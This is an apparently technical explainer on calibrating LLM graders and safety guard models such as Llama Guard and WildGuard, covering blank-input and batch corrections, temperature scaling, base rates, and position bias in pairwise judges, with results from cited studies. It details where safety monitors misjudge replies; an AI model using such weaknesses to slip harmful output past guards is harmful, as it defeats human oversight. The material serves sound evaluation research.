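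Suppose a grader gives a blank input a 0.20 probability of being unsafe and gives a reply 0.30. Dividing the reply's probability for each label by the blank input's gives 0.30/0.20 = 1.5 for "unsafe" and 0.70/0.80 = 0.875 for "safe". The corrected probability of "unsafe" is 1.5/(1.5 + 0.875) = 0.63, so the grader now flags the reply.

Now suppose the batch average for "unsafe" is 0.08 and a reply gets 0.10. The scores are 0.10/0.08 = 1.25 for "unsafe" and 0.90/0.92 = 0.978 for "safe", so the corrected probability of "unsafe" is 0.56. The correction flags a reply that the grader rated 90% likely to be safe, because the average rating in the batch was 92%.

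| Original probability of "unsafe" | Corrected, blank at 0.20 | Corrected, batch average 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The same result in log-odds is

corrected log-odds = log-odds(p) − log-odds(b)

The correction subtracts one constant from every text's log-odds. If the reference contains no evidence, that constant is the offset. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, write all the corrections in this form, as a cut-off on the log-odds. Zhao and colleagues also considered subtracting the blank's probabilities instead of dividing by them. With two labels this gives the condition p − b > (1 − p) − (1 − b), which again simplifies to p > b, so both methods give the same verdicts with different confidences.

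The batch correction has two versions, which can set very different thresholds. Liu and colleagues average the probabilities, as in the formula above, while Zhou and colleagues averaged log-probabilities in their experiments. Suppose nine replies get 0.01 and one gets 0.71. The average probability is 0.08, but the average log-odds is about −4.05, which gives a threshold of 0.017. A reply at 0.05 would therefore pass under the first version but be flagged under the second. Guard models often give probabilities close to 0 or 1, so a paper that reports a batch correction should specify which average it used.

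### Why the ranking doesn't change

Subtracting the same constant from two numbers can't change which is larger. If a grader gives reply A a higher probability of being unsafe than reply B, it still does after the correction. This is why each column of the table rises from top to bottom.

A grader might assign four replies harm probabilities of 0.02, 0.06, 0.10 and 0.40, when only those at 0.06 and 0.40 are harmful. With a threshold of 0.5, it misses both harmful replies. A batch correction that lowers the threshold to 0.08 catches the one at 0.40, but it also flags the harmless reply at 0.10 and still misses the harmful one at 0.06. No threshold can catch both harmful replies without flagging the harmless one at 0.10, because the grader ranked it above the harmful reply at 0.06.

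Discrimination is a grader's ability to rank harmful texts above harmless ones. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. These corrections do not change this area. They change the true and false positive rates together, and evaluators could get the same verdicts by setting the threshold by hand.

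Accuracy can still improve if 0.5 was a bad threshold. For one sentiment prompt, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 called too many reviews positive at a threshold of 0.5 but reached 94% accuracy at 0.68, because its scores already ranked most positive reviews above negative ones.

Instruction-tuned models seem to gain less from these corrections. Bhatt and Ivanova tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on four sets of yes-no questions. On average across the four sets, the blank-input correction raised the base model's accuracy by 9.3 points and the batch correction raised it by 13.3. For the instruction-tuned version, each correction added only about 1.7 points on average, and accuracy fell slightly on some sets. On four-option questions, the blank-input correction lowered the base model's accuracy by 9.5 to 14 points and the tuned model's by up to 1.7.

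They also used their own variant of the batch correction to test whether an offset estimated in one setting works in another. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of the benefit. Only about 10% of transfers between prompts or between models succeeded, compared with 22% of transfers between datasets. An evaluator who rewrites a grader's prompt should therefore estimate the offset again.

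Guo and Yuan studied cases in which a model gives nearly every text the same label. They tested five models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on 20 pairs of label words, including "safe" and "unsafe", with equal numbers of texts in each class. In one set of 86 combinations of model and label pair, 45 had this problem. Correcting with a blank input restored a reasonable balance of labels in 16 of the 45, and correcting with random words also did so in 16. Correcting with the batch average restored balance in all 45, but accuracy recovered in only 36. In the other nine, the log-odds of the two classes overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them well. The restored balance is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because centring the log-odds on a balanced test set will usually split the labels about evenly.

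*Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (Gundem, Dong and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument about a model that is right only 30% of the time on two balanced classes. Moving the threshold gets it to 50% at best, which is no better than guessing. The paper proposes learning a multiplier as well as a constant, so that the corrected log-odds are w × log-odds + c. Unlike a positive w, which preserves the ranking, a negative w reverses it, and this helps if the model has the labels backwards. Most graders shouldn't need this reversal, because even a weak grader usually ranks harmful texts above harmless ones more often than not.

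The argument covers only two labels and one constant. With a third label such as "controversial", the corrections can change how texts rank by their probability of "unsafe". Suppose the reference probabilities are 0.2 for "safe", 0.7 for "controversial" and 0.1 for "unsafe". One reply gets 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30 for these labels, and another gets 0.05, 0.70 and 0.25. The first reply has the higher probability of "unsafe" before the correction, but afterwards it has 0.49 and the second has 0.67.

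The ranking can also change if different texts get different constants. This happens when evaluators pool verdicts from several prompts and correct each prompt separately. Doing so can improve the ranking, because a 0.3 from a lenient prompt isn't equivalent to a 0.3 from a strict one. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) addresses the case where the worked examples vary from text to text. A single estimate of the prior can then be wrong for many texts, but estimating it separately for each text takes a lot of computation. Separate constants can also do harm. Guo and Yuan tried a variant of the PMI score in which the reference for each text is the same text without the worked examples. It repaired 4 of the 45 collapsed cases and broke 5 of the 41 others.

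### Is a blank neutral?

"N/A" in place of a film review is neither positive nor negative, so a 50% probability for each label is a sensible target. Safety labels aren't symmetrical in this way, because a text with no content can't contain anything harmful. Liu and colleagues remark that a guard model should logically classify a blank reply as safe.

The correction treats all of the blank input's log-odds as offset. Llama Guard 3 gives "safe" a probability of 90.5% on a single space, which is a log-odds of −2.25 for "unsafe". Suppose −1.5 of this is a correct response to an empty message and only −0.75 is offset. The right threshold would then be 0.32, but the correction would set it at 0.095 and flag many texts it shouldn't. A blank run can't show how much of the −2.25 is offset.

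The problem is worse when the model is more confident about a blank input. The guard model WildGuard gave a single space a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction, applied literally, would make it flag every message with more than a 0.5% probability of being unsafe. Other rubrics have the same problem. If a grader scores helpfulness from 1 to 5, a blank answer should get a 1, not equal probabilities for all five scores.

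Even for sentiment, the usual blank inputs aren't entirely neutral. Fei and colleagues found that correcting GPT-J with "N/A" biased it towards "positive", and that a longer string of "N/A" strengthened this bias. Random English words didn't have this effect.

Blank inputs are even harder to use when a prompt contains two texts. Zhou and colleagues studied a task in which the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. When both were replaced with "N/A", the model leaned towards answering yes, perhaps because the two strings match. The blank-input correction then lowered the smaller PaLM 2 model's accuracy from 81.2% to 56.9%, while the batch correction raised it from 81.2% to 82.5%.

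A guard model that classifies replies takes both the request and the reply as input, and evaluators can blank both or only the reply. With both blank, Llama Guard 3 gave "unsafe" a probability of 1.2%. Liu and colleagues then left only the reply blank and used 100 safe and 100 unsafe requests. The average probability of "unsafe" was 37% with the safe requests and 84% with the unsafe ones. A threshold set from a blank input could therefore be 0.012, 0.37 or 0.84. Much of this guard's verdict on a reply seems to be a verdict on the request, and no single constant can correct for that.

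A blank input can also miss part of the offset. Guo and Yuan compared the log-odds on blanks with the average log-odds on real texts in the 38 most severe of their collapsed cases. In the 18 cases where the blank accounted for less than 55% of the average, the blank-input correction never restored the balance of labels. The rest of the offset in those cases appeared only when the prompt contained a real text.

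### Closed models and graders that reason first

All four methods need label probabilities, which many graders don't provide. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), which compares ways to reduce bias in graders, the graders return the verdict as a field in a structured answer, next to any scores or written reasoning. Evaluators who have only a final verdict for each text can't adjust the decision threshold.

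Running the grader many times and counting the verdicts gives a rough estimate of the probability, but the estimate is poor when the probability is near 0 or 1, where precision matters most. If a grader calls a blank input safe in 20 runs out of 20, its true probability of "unsafe" could be 0.0001, but it could also be 0.04, since that result would still occur 44% of the time at 0.04. These two values would lead to very different thresholds.

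Even when the label probabilities are available, they are harder to correct if the grader reasons before giving its verdict. Suppose a grader first writes that a reply contains usable instructions for a weapon. The label "unsafe" may then have a probability of 0.999, or a log-odds of 6.9, and a correction of 1.5 in either direction wouldn't change the verdict. Any preference for one verdict may already have affected the reasoning. A blank input doesn't help much, because the grader will reason about the missing text, and the resulting label probabilities may not resemble those that follow reasoning about a real reply.

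The tests by Bhatt and Ivanova and by Guo and Yuan read the label straight after the prompt, so they provide little evidence about graders that reason first. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) uses two other methods on three recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6, run with their default reasoning. One method adds a warning about a particular bias to the prompt, and the other asks the model to look for bias in its first verdict and then decide again. Neither needs label probabilities. Either can improve or worsen a grader's ranking of texts, so evaluators need labelled examples to find out whether it helps.

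## Blank-input and batch corrections tested on safety classifiers

Liu and colleagues ran the first direct test of these corrections on guard models in October 2024. They tested nine open models: three generations of Llama Guard, two versions of NVIDIA's Aegis-Guard, WildGuard, MD-Judge and two classifiers from the jailbreak benchmark HarmBench. Six graded both prompts and replies, and the other three graded only replies. The test covered twelve datasets, including one of jailbreak attempts.

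The researchers tested three corrections on each guard. They used a single space as the input for the blank-input correction and the whole test set for the batch correction. For temperature scaling, they fitted one temperature per guard on XSTest, a set of 450 labelled prompts. They measured expected calibration error, the gap between a guard's confidence and its accuracy, before and after correction. They did not report accuracy or error rates for the corrected guards, so the results don't show whether more of the verdicts were right.

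### Empty prompts and empty replies

When the whole prompt was one space, the probability of "safe" ranged from 29.4% for Aegis-Guard-Defensive, the only model that leaned towards "unsafe", to 99.5% for WildGuard. Aegis-Guard-Permissive was close to even at 53.1%, and the three Llama Guards were between 75.5% and 98.9%. Replacing the space with the word "unsafe" cut the first Llama Guard's probability of "safe" from 75.5% to 18.2%, although the word alone is not a harmful request. Testing with a blank input can't detect this kind of reaction to vocabulary.

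The first two generations of Llama Guard, like Llama Guard 3, were supposed to grade an empty reply, but their scores depended on the user's request. When the request was harmless, they gave "safe" a probability of 62% or 63%. When it was harmful, that probability fell to 29.0% for the first generation and 21.5% for the second.

Grading the request instead of the reply leads to many errors. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, collected 41,944 replies from seven open models. The labels for prompt and reply agreed in only 50.5% of cases, mostly because the models answered malicious prompts safely. (Some of those prompts were attempts to override the model's instructions, and such attempts don't necessarily ask for anything harmful.) In one run, Llama Guard 3 was given only the prompts. It flagged 73% of the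 cases with harmful replies, but only 5% of all the cases it flagged had harmful replies.

### Calibration error after each correction

The table gives the average calibration error in percent, over seven prompt datasets and four reply datasets. Lower is better.

| Guard | Prompts: none | Blank | Batch | Temp. | Replies: none | Blank | Batch | Temp. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 25.8 | 29.1 | 26.3 | 22.7 | 19.1 | 20.5 | 19.4 |
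| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 20.0 | 24.1 | 22.2 | 23.2 | 30.2 | 23.6 | 20.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 21.3 | 16.1 | 24.0 | 30.6 | 23.7 | 22.0 |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 22.7 | 21.7 | 29.5 | 22.8 | 26.1 | 19.0 | 23.3 | 24.2 |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 22.0 | 21.8 | 28.7 | 21.7 | 19.4 | 20.0 | 22.1 | 18.9 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 24.1 | 21.3 | 14.0 | 18.8 | 20.8 | 18.6 | 18.3 |
| HarmBench-Llama | | | | | 28.0 | 38.4 | 27.6 | 26.2 |
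| HarmBench-Mistral | | | | | 17.8 | 26.5 | 19.0 | 14.6 |
| MD-Judge | | | | | 11.4 | 33.3 | 14.6 | 14.5 |

On prompts, the blank-input correction lowered the average error of every guard except WildGuard, though sometimes by very little. On replies, it raised the error of seven of the nine guards and nearly tripled MD-Judge's. The batch correction raised the error of all six guards on prompts and had mixed results on replies. Temperature scaling did little on prompts but lowered the error of eight guards on replies. Liu and colleagues conclude that the blank-input correction suits prompts and temperature scaling suits replies. They suggest that a blank input poorly represents a long exchange, and that the batch correction performed poorly because the datasets contain very different shares of harmful text.

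### How the mix of texts shapes the result

The share of harmful text probably explains much of the blank-input result too. Two of the seven prompt datasets, SimpleSafetyTests and the HarmBench prompts, contain only harmful prompts. The next table shows calibration error on each dataset for WildGuard, which leaned furthest towards "safe" on a blank input, and for Aegis-Guard-Defensive, which leaned towards "unsafe".

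| Prompt dataset | Harmful | WildGuard: none | Blank | Batch | Aegis-Defensive: none | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100% | 4.4 | 0.2 | 25.2 | 9.7 | 17.7 |
| HarmBench | 100% | 6.3 | 0.1 | 30.6 | 50.5 | 58.7 |
| Aegis | 65% | 12.0 | 26.5 | 12.7 | 16.4 | 22.0 |
| XSTest | 44% | 5.0 | 25.5 | 3.8 | 23.5 | 16.3 |
| WildGuardMix | 44% | 19.7 | 18.6 | 19.5 | 8.0 | 12.4 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 31% | 33.8 | 58.7 | 33.6 | 30.2 | 15.6 |
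| ToxicChat | 13% | 19.8 | 39.0 | 23.8 | 20.5 | 9.5 |

With WildGuard's threshold lowered to about 0.5%, a prompt that it originally rated 1% likely to be unsafe is rated 67%. On test sets where every prompt is harmful, this can only help. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) warns that a constant prediction looks good if it happens to match the share of positives. A guard that answered "unsafe" to everything with complete confidence would therefore have no calibration error on these sets. On the OpenAI Moderation prompts, 69% of which are harmless, such a guard would have a calibration error of 69%, compared with 58.7% for the corrected WildGuard.

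The batch correction does the reverse on the all-harmful sets. WildGuard correctly gives nearly all of those prompts a high probability of "unsafe", but the correction treats the high average as bias. It then lowers the probability for every prompt, which changes some verdicts to "safe".

Aegis-Guard-Defensive provides a check on this explanation because the blank-input correction makes it more lenient. Its error rose on both all-harmful sets and fell on the two sets with the most harmless prompts, the opposite of WildGuard. Across the six guards, the direction each one leaned on the blank input predicts whether its error rose or fell in all 12 results on the all-harmful sets and in 11 of 12 on OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat. Without the two all-harmful sets, the correction would have lowered the average error of only two guards instead of five.

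This is an inference from published calibration errors, since the corrected verdicts are missing. An exception is WildGuard, whose calibration error hardly changed on WildGuardMix, perhaps because its probabilities on that dataset were too extreme for the shift to matter.

The replies provide a clearer test of the blank-input correction because one dataset, SafeRLHF, is exactly half harmful. MD-Judge gave an empty exchange an 89.3% probability of being safe. If that reflected an unwanted bias, removing it should have reduced the error on a balanced dataset, but the error rose from 9.4% to 35.9%. The 89.3% probably reflected mostly a correct judgment that an empty exchange is safe.

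The batch correction worked clearly better on datasets with a balanced mix of harmful and harmless replies. On the three reply datasets that are between 45% and 55% harmful, it lowered the error or left it unchanged in 26 of 27 combinations of guard and dataset, though the gains were usually small. On the WildGuardMix replies, 17% of which are harmful, it raised the error of seven of the nine guards, and MD-Judge's error rose from 7.7% to 22.9%.

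### Temperature scaling

Evaluators fit a temperature by running the guard on labelled texts and choosing the value that makes the correct labels most probable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes temperature scaling as a special case of Platt scaling, which also fits a constant shift from the labelled texts. Platt scaling can therefore correct both overconfidence and a fixed preference for one label.

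A temperature fitted on one dataset may not suit another. Liu and colleagues refitted the temperature for the Llama Guards on 100 examples from WildGuardMix, one of the test datasets. For Llama Guard 3 on prompts, the XSTest temperature lowered the error only from 20.5% to 20.4%, while the new one lowered it to 16.4%. On replies, the XSTest temperature raised the error from 11.1% to 13.0%, while the new one lowered it to 8.6%.

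Temperature scaling can't change which label is most probable, so it can't change an attack success rate based on counted verdicts. It matters only if evaluators use the probabilities themselves, for instance to decide which replies a person should check. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested six general chat models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. A single temperature per model cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, but large classification errors remained. Both before and after the correction, Llama-3.1-8B, which needed the highest temperature (9.0), wrongly flagged 85% of the harmless items, and OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful ones.

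Score corrections may have little to adjust in guards that reason before answering. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a guard that returns only a label with one that reasons first. Temperature scaling lowered the label-only guard's calibration error from 4.3% to 1.5%. For the reasoning guard, 99.8% of scores were at zero or one.

### Later tests on guard models

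Confidence is still a weak point of newer guards. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) ranks Qwen3Guard and WildGuard among the best at classification but reports that their confidence is less reliable. Even so, few studies since 2024 have tested the blank-input and batch corrections on guards.

*SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied all three corrections to the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, with the goal of identifying texts that it gets wrong and a larger guard gets right. One simple rule sent a text to the larger guard whenever the small guard was uncertain, with a probability of "unsafe" between about 0.11 and 0.89. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 as the larger guard, this rule had an average F1 of 0.346 without a correction. The blank-input and batch corrections both lowered it to 0.311. Temperature scaling lowered it to 0.259, probably because it moved probabilities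 closer to 0.5 and so put more texts in the uncertain range. The experiment tested how well the rule chose which guard should grade a text, so it is only weak evidence about whether the small guard's own verdicts improved.

In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing the verdicts. They fine-tuned a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard and tested it on three benchmarks of agent behaviour and custom policies. The average calibration error was 30.0% without a correction, 18.5% with temperature scaling and 15.3% with the blank-input correction. Training the guard to avoid overconfidence worked better than either, with an error of 7.9%.

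On one benchmark, the guard's F1 was about two points lower with the blank-input correction than without it. F1 fell by the same amount with temperature scaling, which can't change a verdict, so something other than the correction probably caused the drop. Compared with the temperature-scaled guard, the blank-input correction changed F1 by at most 0.3 points on any benchmark. The correction therefore seems to have improved this guard's confidence without much effect on its verdicts. Pham and colleagues did not test a batch correction.

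### Batch correction when harm is rare

In many safety tests, only a few replies are harmful. Suppose a test has 1,000 replies, 20 of them (2%) harmful, and the grader's probabilities are exactly right, so one in twenty of the replies it rates as 5% likely to be harmful actually is.

| Probability of "unsafe" | Replies | Truly harmful | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 15 | 12 | 0.995 |
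| 0.05 | 100 | 5 | 0.72 |
| 0.0034 | 885 | 3 | 0.14 |

Before the correction, the grader flags the 15 replies in the top row, giving a harm rate of 1.5%. The average probability of "unsafe" is 0.02, so the batch correction lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.02. The grader now flags 115 replies, giving a harm rate of 11.5%. Of the 100 additional replies it flags, five are harmful and 95 are false alarms. The average corrected probability is 21%, ten times the true rate.

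This grader's average score was low only because few replies were harmful, so it had no bias to remove. Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities would give the same verdicts here. If the scores were more evenly spread, a threshold at the average log-odds could fall in the middle of the harmless replies and flag nearly half the batch.

Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, varied the share of unsafe items directly. They tested 14 small general-purpose models, not guard models, that read both images and text. Each model labeled scenes safe or unsafe given what the user wanted to do there. On a benchmark with equal numbers of safe and unsafe scenes, the batch correction raised one model's accuracy from 72.8% to 79.0%, compared with 79.1% for the best possible threshold.

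The correction helped less when only 10% of the scenes were unsafe. Among the models that ranked scenes reasonably well, it typically recovered 31% of what the best threshold could gain, down from 66% on the balanced benchmark. On another benchmark, it made the labels worse. When every scene was unsafe, applying the correction to the average of two models' scores flagged only about half of them.

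One alternative is to set the threshold on a reference set and then freeze it. For the model in the example above, this kept balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe scenes) at 79.1% for both mixes, while accuracy with the batch correction fell from 78.7% to 72.8%. But a frozen threshold needs a suitable reference set. On a third benchmark, the same model reached about 62% with a frozen threshold and about 71% with the batch correction.

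A 2% harm rate is realistic. In Mishra and colleagues' collection, 3.7% of all replies were harmful, with rates for individual models ranging from 1.5% to 6.2%. Correcting each model's replies as a separate batch would tend to give the safest model the strictest threshold, because its average probability of "unsafe" would be the lowest. The correction would then hide part of the difference between models that the evaluation was meant to measure.

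### When a lean towards "safe" is a base rate

A good grader should take into account how common harm is. By Bayes' rule,

log-odds of "unsafe" = evidence from the text + log-odds of the prevalence

where the evidence is the logarithm of how much more likely the text is among harmful replies than among harmless ones. At a prevalence of 2%, the second term is −3.9. It is the same for every text, so it looks exactly like an offset, but it belongs in the sum. The grader in the worked example needs it to get its probabilities right.

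Evaluators should keep this constant when it matches the set they are grading and they want accurate probabilities or the fewest errors, and change it when the proportion of harmful replies changes. If a grader learned from ordinary traffic with 2% harm and then grades jailbreak replies of which half are harmful, its log-odds need an extra 3.9. A grader that learned from a balanced set needs the opposite adjustment before it grades ordinary traffic. A blank input doesn't reveal the right constant in either case, because it contains no information about how common harm is.

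A small labelled sample can show how large the correction should be. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026), a study of clinical risk scores, fits the shift that makes the average corrected probability equal the prevalence in a labelled pilot sample. In the worked example, that shift would be zero. The same method would work for a safety grader whose probabilities are accessible, if the pilot sample contains enough harmful replies to estimate a low rate.

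The best threshold also depends on how serious a miss is compared with a false alarm. In Hu's comparison, OLMo-2-7B did best when at most 5% of items were harmful and both errors counted equally, even though it missed more than half of the harmful items. When a miss counted ten times as much as a false alarm, models with fewer misses did better. A moderator of ordinary traffic and a grader that looks for rare dangerous replies may therefore need different thresholds on the same probabilities.

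When comparing models, a base rate of 2% might suit the average model but be too high for one that gives harmful replies 1% of the time and too low for one at 6%. Giving each model its own base rate would require knowing the result in advance. It is safer to use one fixed threshold for all of them and correct the reported rates afterwards with human labels. That threshold still shouldn't be so strict that it flags replies too readily. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out that grading errors push the measured rate upwards when violations are rare. If 2% of replies are harmful, a false positive rate of 2% adds about 20 false flags per 1,000 replies, which is as many as there are harmful replies.

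## Preferences for a position, and averaging over orders

Many graders that compare two answers favour one because of its place in the prompt. Evaluators can detect this without human labels by swapping the order of the answers and grading them again. If a different answer wins, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong, whatever the true ranking is. The flip rate is the share of pairs whose winner changes after the swap.

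### How large position preferences are

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, tested four graders on summaries of 200 Guardian science articles. Four models wrote the summaries, keeping each one to about a tenth of its article's length so that length would matter less. Every grader compared 1,200 pairs in both orders and had to pick a winner. The researchers used two prompt layouts, with the article either before or after the summaries.

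| Grader | Layout | Flip rate | Chose first slot twice | Chose second slot twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Article first | 53.2% | 52.2% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Summaries first | 32.7% | 7.2% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Article first | 28.0% | 10.7% | 17.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Summaries first | 45.9% | 10.2% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | Article first | 27.1% | 15.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | Summaries first | 48.6% | 8.4% | 40.2% |
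| GPT-OSS-120b | Article first | 25.2% | 19.2% | 5.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Summaries first | 23.7% | 11.3% | 12.3% |

In seven of the eight rows, the model favours the slot next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 went from an extreme preference for the first summary to a clear preference for the second when the article moved. An evaluator who changes the layout of a grader's prompt therefore has to measure the preference again.

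The last two columns help separate bias from noise. With the summaries first, GPT-OSS-120b flipped on almost a quarter of the pairs, but the flips were split about evenly between the slots. Near-ties decided at random would produce the same pattern. DeepSeek-V3.1's split of 52 to 1 is too uneven to be noise.

These flip rates are probably higher than they would be for most comparisons, because the summaries were so alike. Zarei and colleagues suggest that graders choose by position when they can't tell which summary is better. They found only weak support for this, since the pairs that flipped were barely more similar in wording than the pairs that didn't. But this is also weak evidence against the idea, because two summaries can share most of their words and still differ in quality.

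The size of the preference also varies greatly between models. In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) fitted a statistical model to three graders' verdicts on pairs of summaries from the SummEval benchmark. Converted to log-odds, the estimated preference for the second slot was 0.22 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 1.14 for GPT-4o-mini and 4.70 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Forced to choose between two equally good summaries, the graders would pick the second one 55%, 76% and 99% of the time, respectively. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's estimate is compatible with no preference. Of the 795 times Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same slot in both orders, it chose the second slot 794 times.

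Position matters less when one option is clearly right. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct answer to each of the four positions in MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. When the models answered directly, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions was 15.3 points for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Asking the models to think step by step cut the gap to 5.1 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4, but left GPT-5.2's unchanged. Position had almost no effect on DeepSeek-V3.2 when long-form reasoning was switched on. The gap also varied with language, and was 20.8 points for GPT-5.2 on Chinese questions. The models were answering exam questions, not grading, and a grader that compares two similar replies has much less information to base its choice on.

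### Why swapping the answers works

Suppose a grader compares answers X and Y. Let d be its evidence that X is better, in log-odds, and let b be its preference for whichever answer comes first. In the offset model, the log-odds that X wins are d + b when X comes first and d − b when Y does. With d = 0.4 and b = 1.0:

| Order | Log-odds that X wins | Probability that X wins | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
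| X first | 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 | 0.80 | X |
| Y first | 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6 | 0.35 | Y |

The two verdicts disagree, but the average of the two log-odds is (1.4 − 0.6)/2 = 0.4, which is d. Half their difference is (1.4 + 0.6)/2 = 1.0, which is b. In this model the verdict flips whenever b is larger than d in absolute value, so the flip rate depends on both how close the answers are and how biased the grader is. Zhang and colleagues prove the same result in their notation. They also point out that a single order gives only the sum of d and b, so a strong answer in second place can look the same as a weak one in first place.

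Swapping the answers needs a much weaker assumption than the blank-input and batch corrections do. The swap reverses the sign of the evidence favoring the first slot, so that evidence adds up to zero over the two orders, however good or bad the answers are. The method therefore doesn't depend on how common harmful replies are or whether the two models are equally good. It does assume that b is the same in both orders and that the order doesn't change how the grader reads each answer.

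The constant b can include a preference for a label as well as for a position. Most prompts call the first answer A and the second B, so a grader that favors the letter A appears to favor the first position. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, separated the two preferences on exam questions. They measured how much a model's success at finding the correct answer varied across letters, as a standard deviation in percentage points. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU it was 5.5 with the usual letters, 5.1 with the letters in a scrambled order and 1.0 without letters. Most of that model's apparent position preference was therefore a preference for letters, though some other models kept a pronounced position preference without letters. Swapping the answers while leaving the letters in place cancels both preferences, because each answer gets each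 letter and each position once.

Swapping the order recovers the grader's judgment of the two answers, which may still be wrong. If the grader prefers long answers, that preference favors the longer answer in both orders, so it remains part of d.

Averaging the two probabilities instead of the log-odds is common and picks the same winner, but it understates the margin. In the example, averaging the probabilities gives X a 0.578 chance of winning, while averaging the log-odds gives 0.4, which corresponds to 0.599. The gap grows with the bias. If b were 4.7, roughly the size of Claude Haiku 4.5's preference, the two probabilities would be 0.994 and 0.013, and their average would be 0.504. X would still win, but by so little that rounding or sampling noise could reverse the result.

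### How a slot preference changes rankings

Unlike a label offset, a slot preference helps one candidate at the expense of the other, which can change the winner. If a new model's replies always come first, the new model gets the bonus b in every comparison. Suppose the old model is better by 0.4 in log-odds and b is 1.0. The new model then wins with log-odds of 0.6, or about 65% of the time. Removing the preference cuts its win rate to 40% and puts the old model ahead.

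Randomizing the order of each pair takes no extra computation and removes most of the danger. In the same example, the new model would win 65% of the comparisons in which it comes first and 20% of the others, for an overall win rate of 42%. The better model still leads, but by slightly less than it should. Individual verdicts are still unreliable, so random order is better suited to comparing two models than to choosing between two particular replies.

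Evaluators who have many verdicts can also estimate the slot preference as part of the ranking. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, give each model a score and each grader a slot term, so that the log-odds that model i beats model j are

score(i) − score(j) + b if i comes first, or score(i) − score(j) − b if j comes first

Showing some pairs in both orders is the simplest way to estimate b, but a loop of comparisons also works. Suppose a grader compares P with Q, Q with R, and R with P, always with the first-named model in the first slot. The score differences around the loop add up to zero, so the three log-odds add up to 3b. This assumes each model has one score that holds against every opponent. Cai and colleagues also show that averaged probabilities generally don't fit a statistical model of this kind, which is a reason to remove b from the log-odds before ranking.

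The researchers collected over 410,000 verdicts from 21 graders on three benchmarks that include human preferences, with every comparison shown in both orders. For one test, they kept five order-sensitive graders and discarded verdicts until only 5% of the comparisons had the swapped order. A ranking that ignored order then became markedly worse at predicting held-out human choices, while rankings with a slot term predicted them about as well as before. A script that always puts the new model first creates this kind of imbalance by accident.

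### Averaging, calling a tie, or offering "equal"

Averaging log-odds requires access to the grader's label probabilities. If only its verdicts are available, the usual rule is to declare a tie when the two orders disagree. In the example with d = 0.4, this gives a tie even though the grader does rate X as better. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *CalibraEval* that the rule can discard useful information. It discards a lot when the grader is strongly biased. For example, DeepSeek-V3.1 with the article first would return a tie on more than half of the pairs.

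Discarding small differences can reverse a ranking. Suppose X is better by 0.4 on 90 prompts, Y is better by 1.5 on the other 10, and the slot preference b is 1.0. On the first 90 prompts, the verdict flips when the order is swapped, so they count as ties. Y wins the other 10 in both orders. With half a point for each tie, Y leads by 55 to 45. Averaging the log-odds instead gives X 90 wins out of 100. An evaluator who cares only about large differences might prefer the tie-based result, but the grader's slot preference would then determine what counts as large.

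A third approach is to let the grader answer "equal", so that it doesn't have to fall back on position when it can't separate two answers. When Zarei and colleagues added this option to their plain prompt, order disagreement rose in six of the eight combinations of grader and layout. They counted a pair as a disagreement if the grader chose different summaries in the two orders, or if it answered "equal" in only one of them. For GPT-5-mini with the article first, full reversals fell from 27.1% to 12.8% of pairs, but in another 26.4% the grader answered "equal" in one order and picked a winner in the other.

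The offset model predicts such half-ties. Suppose the grader outputs "equal" whenever the log-odds are between −0.8 and 0.8. With d = 0.4 and b = 1.0, the log-odds are 1.4 when X comes first, so X wins, and −0.6 when X comes second, so the verdict is "equal". The range would have to extend beyond ±1.4 to produce "equal" in both orders.

The offset model can't explain the results for DeepSeek-V3.1. The judge answered "equal" for only one of the 1,200 pairs with the article first, yet its disagreement rose from 53.2% to 69.8%. Merely mentioning the "equal" option in the prompt apparently strengthened its preference for the first slot.

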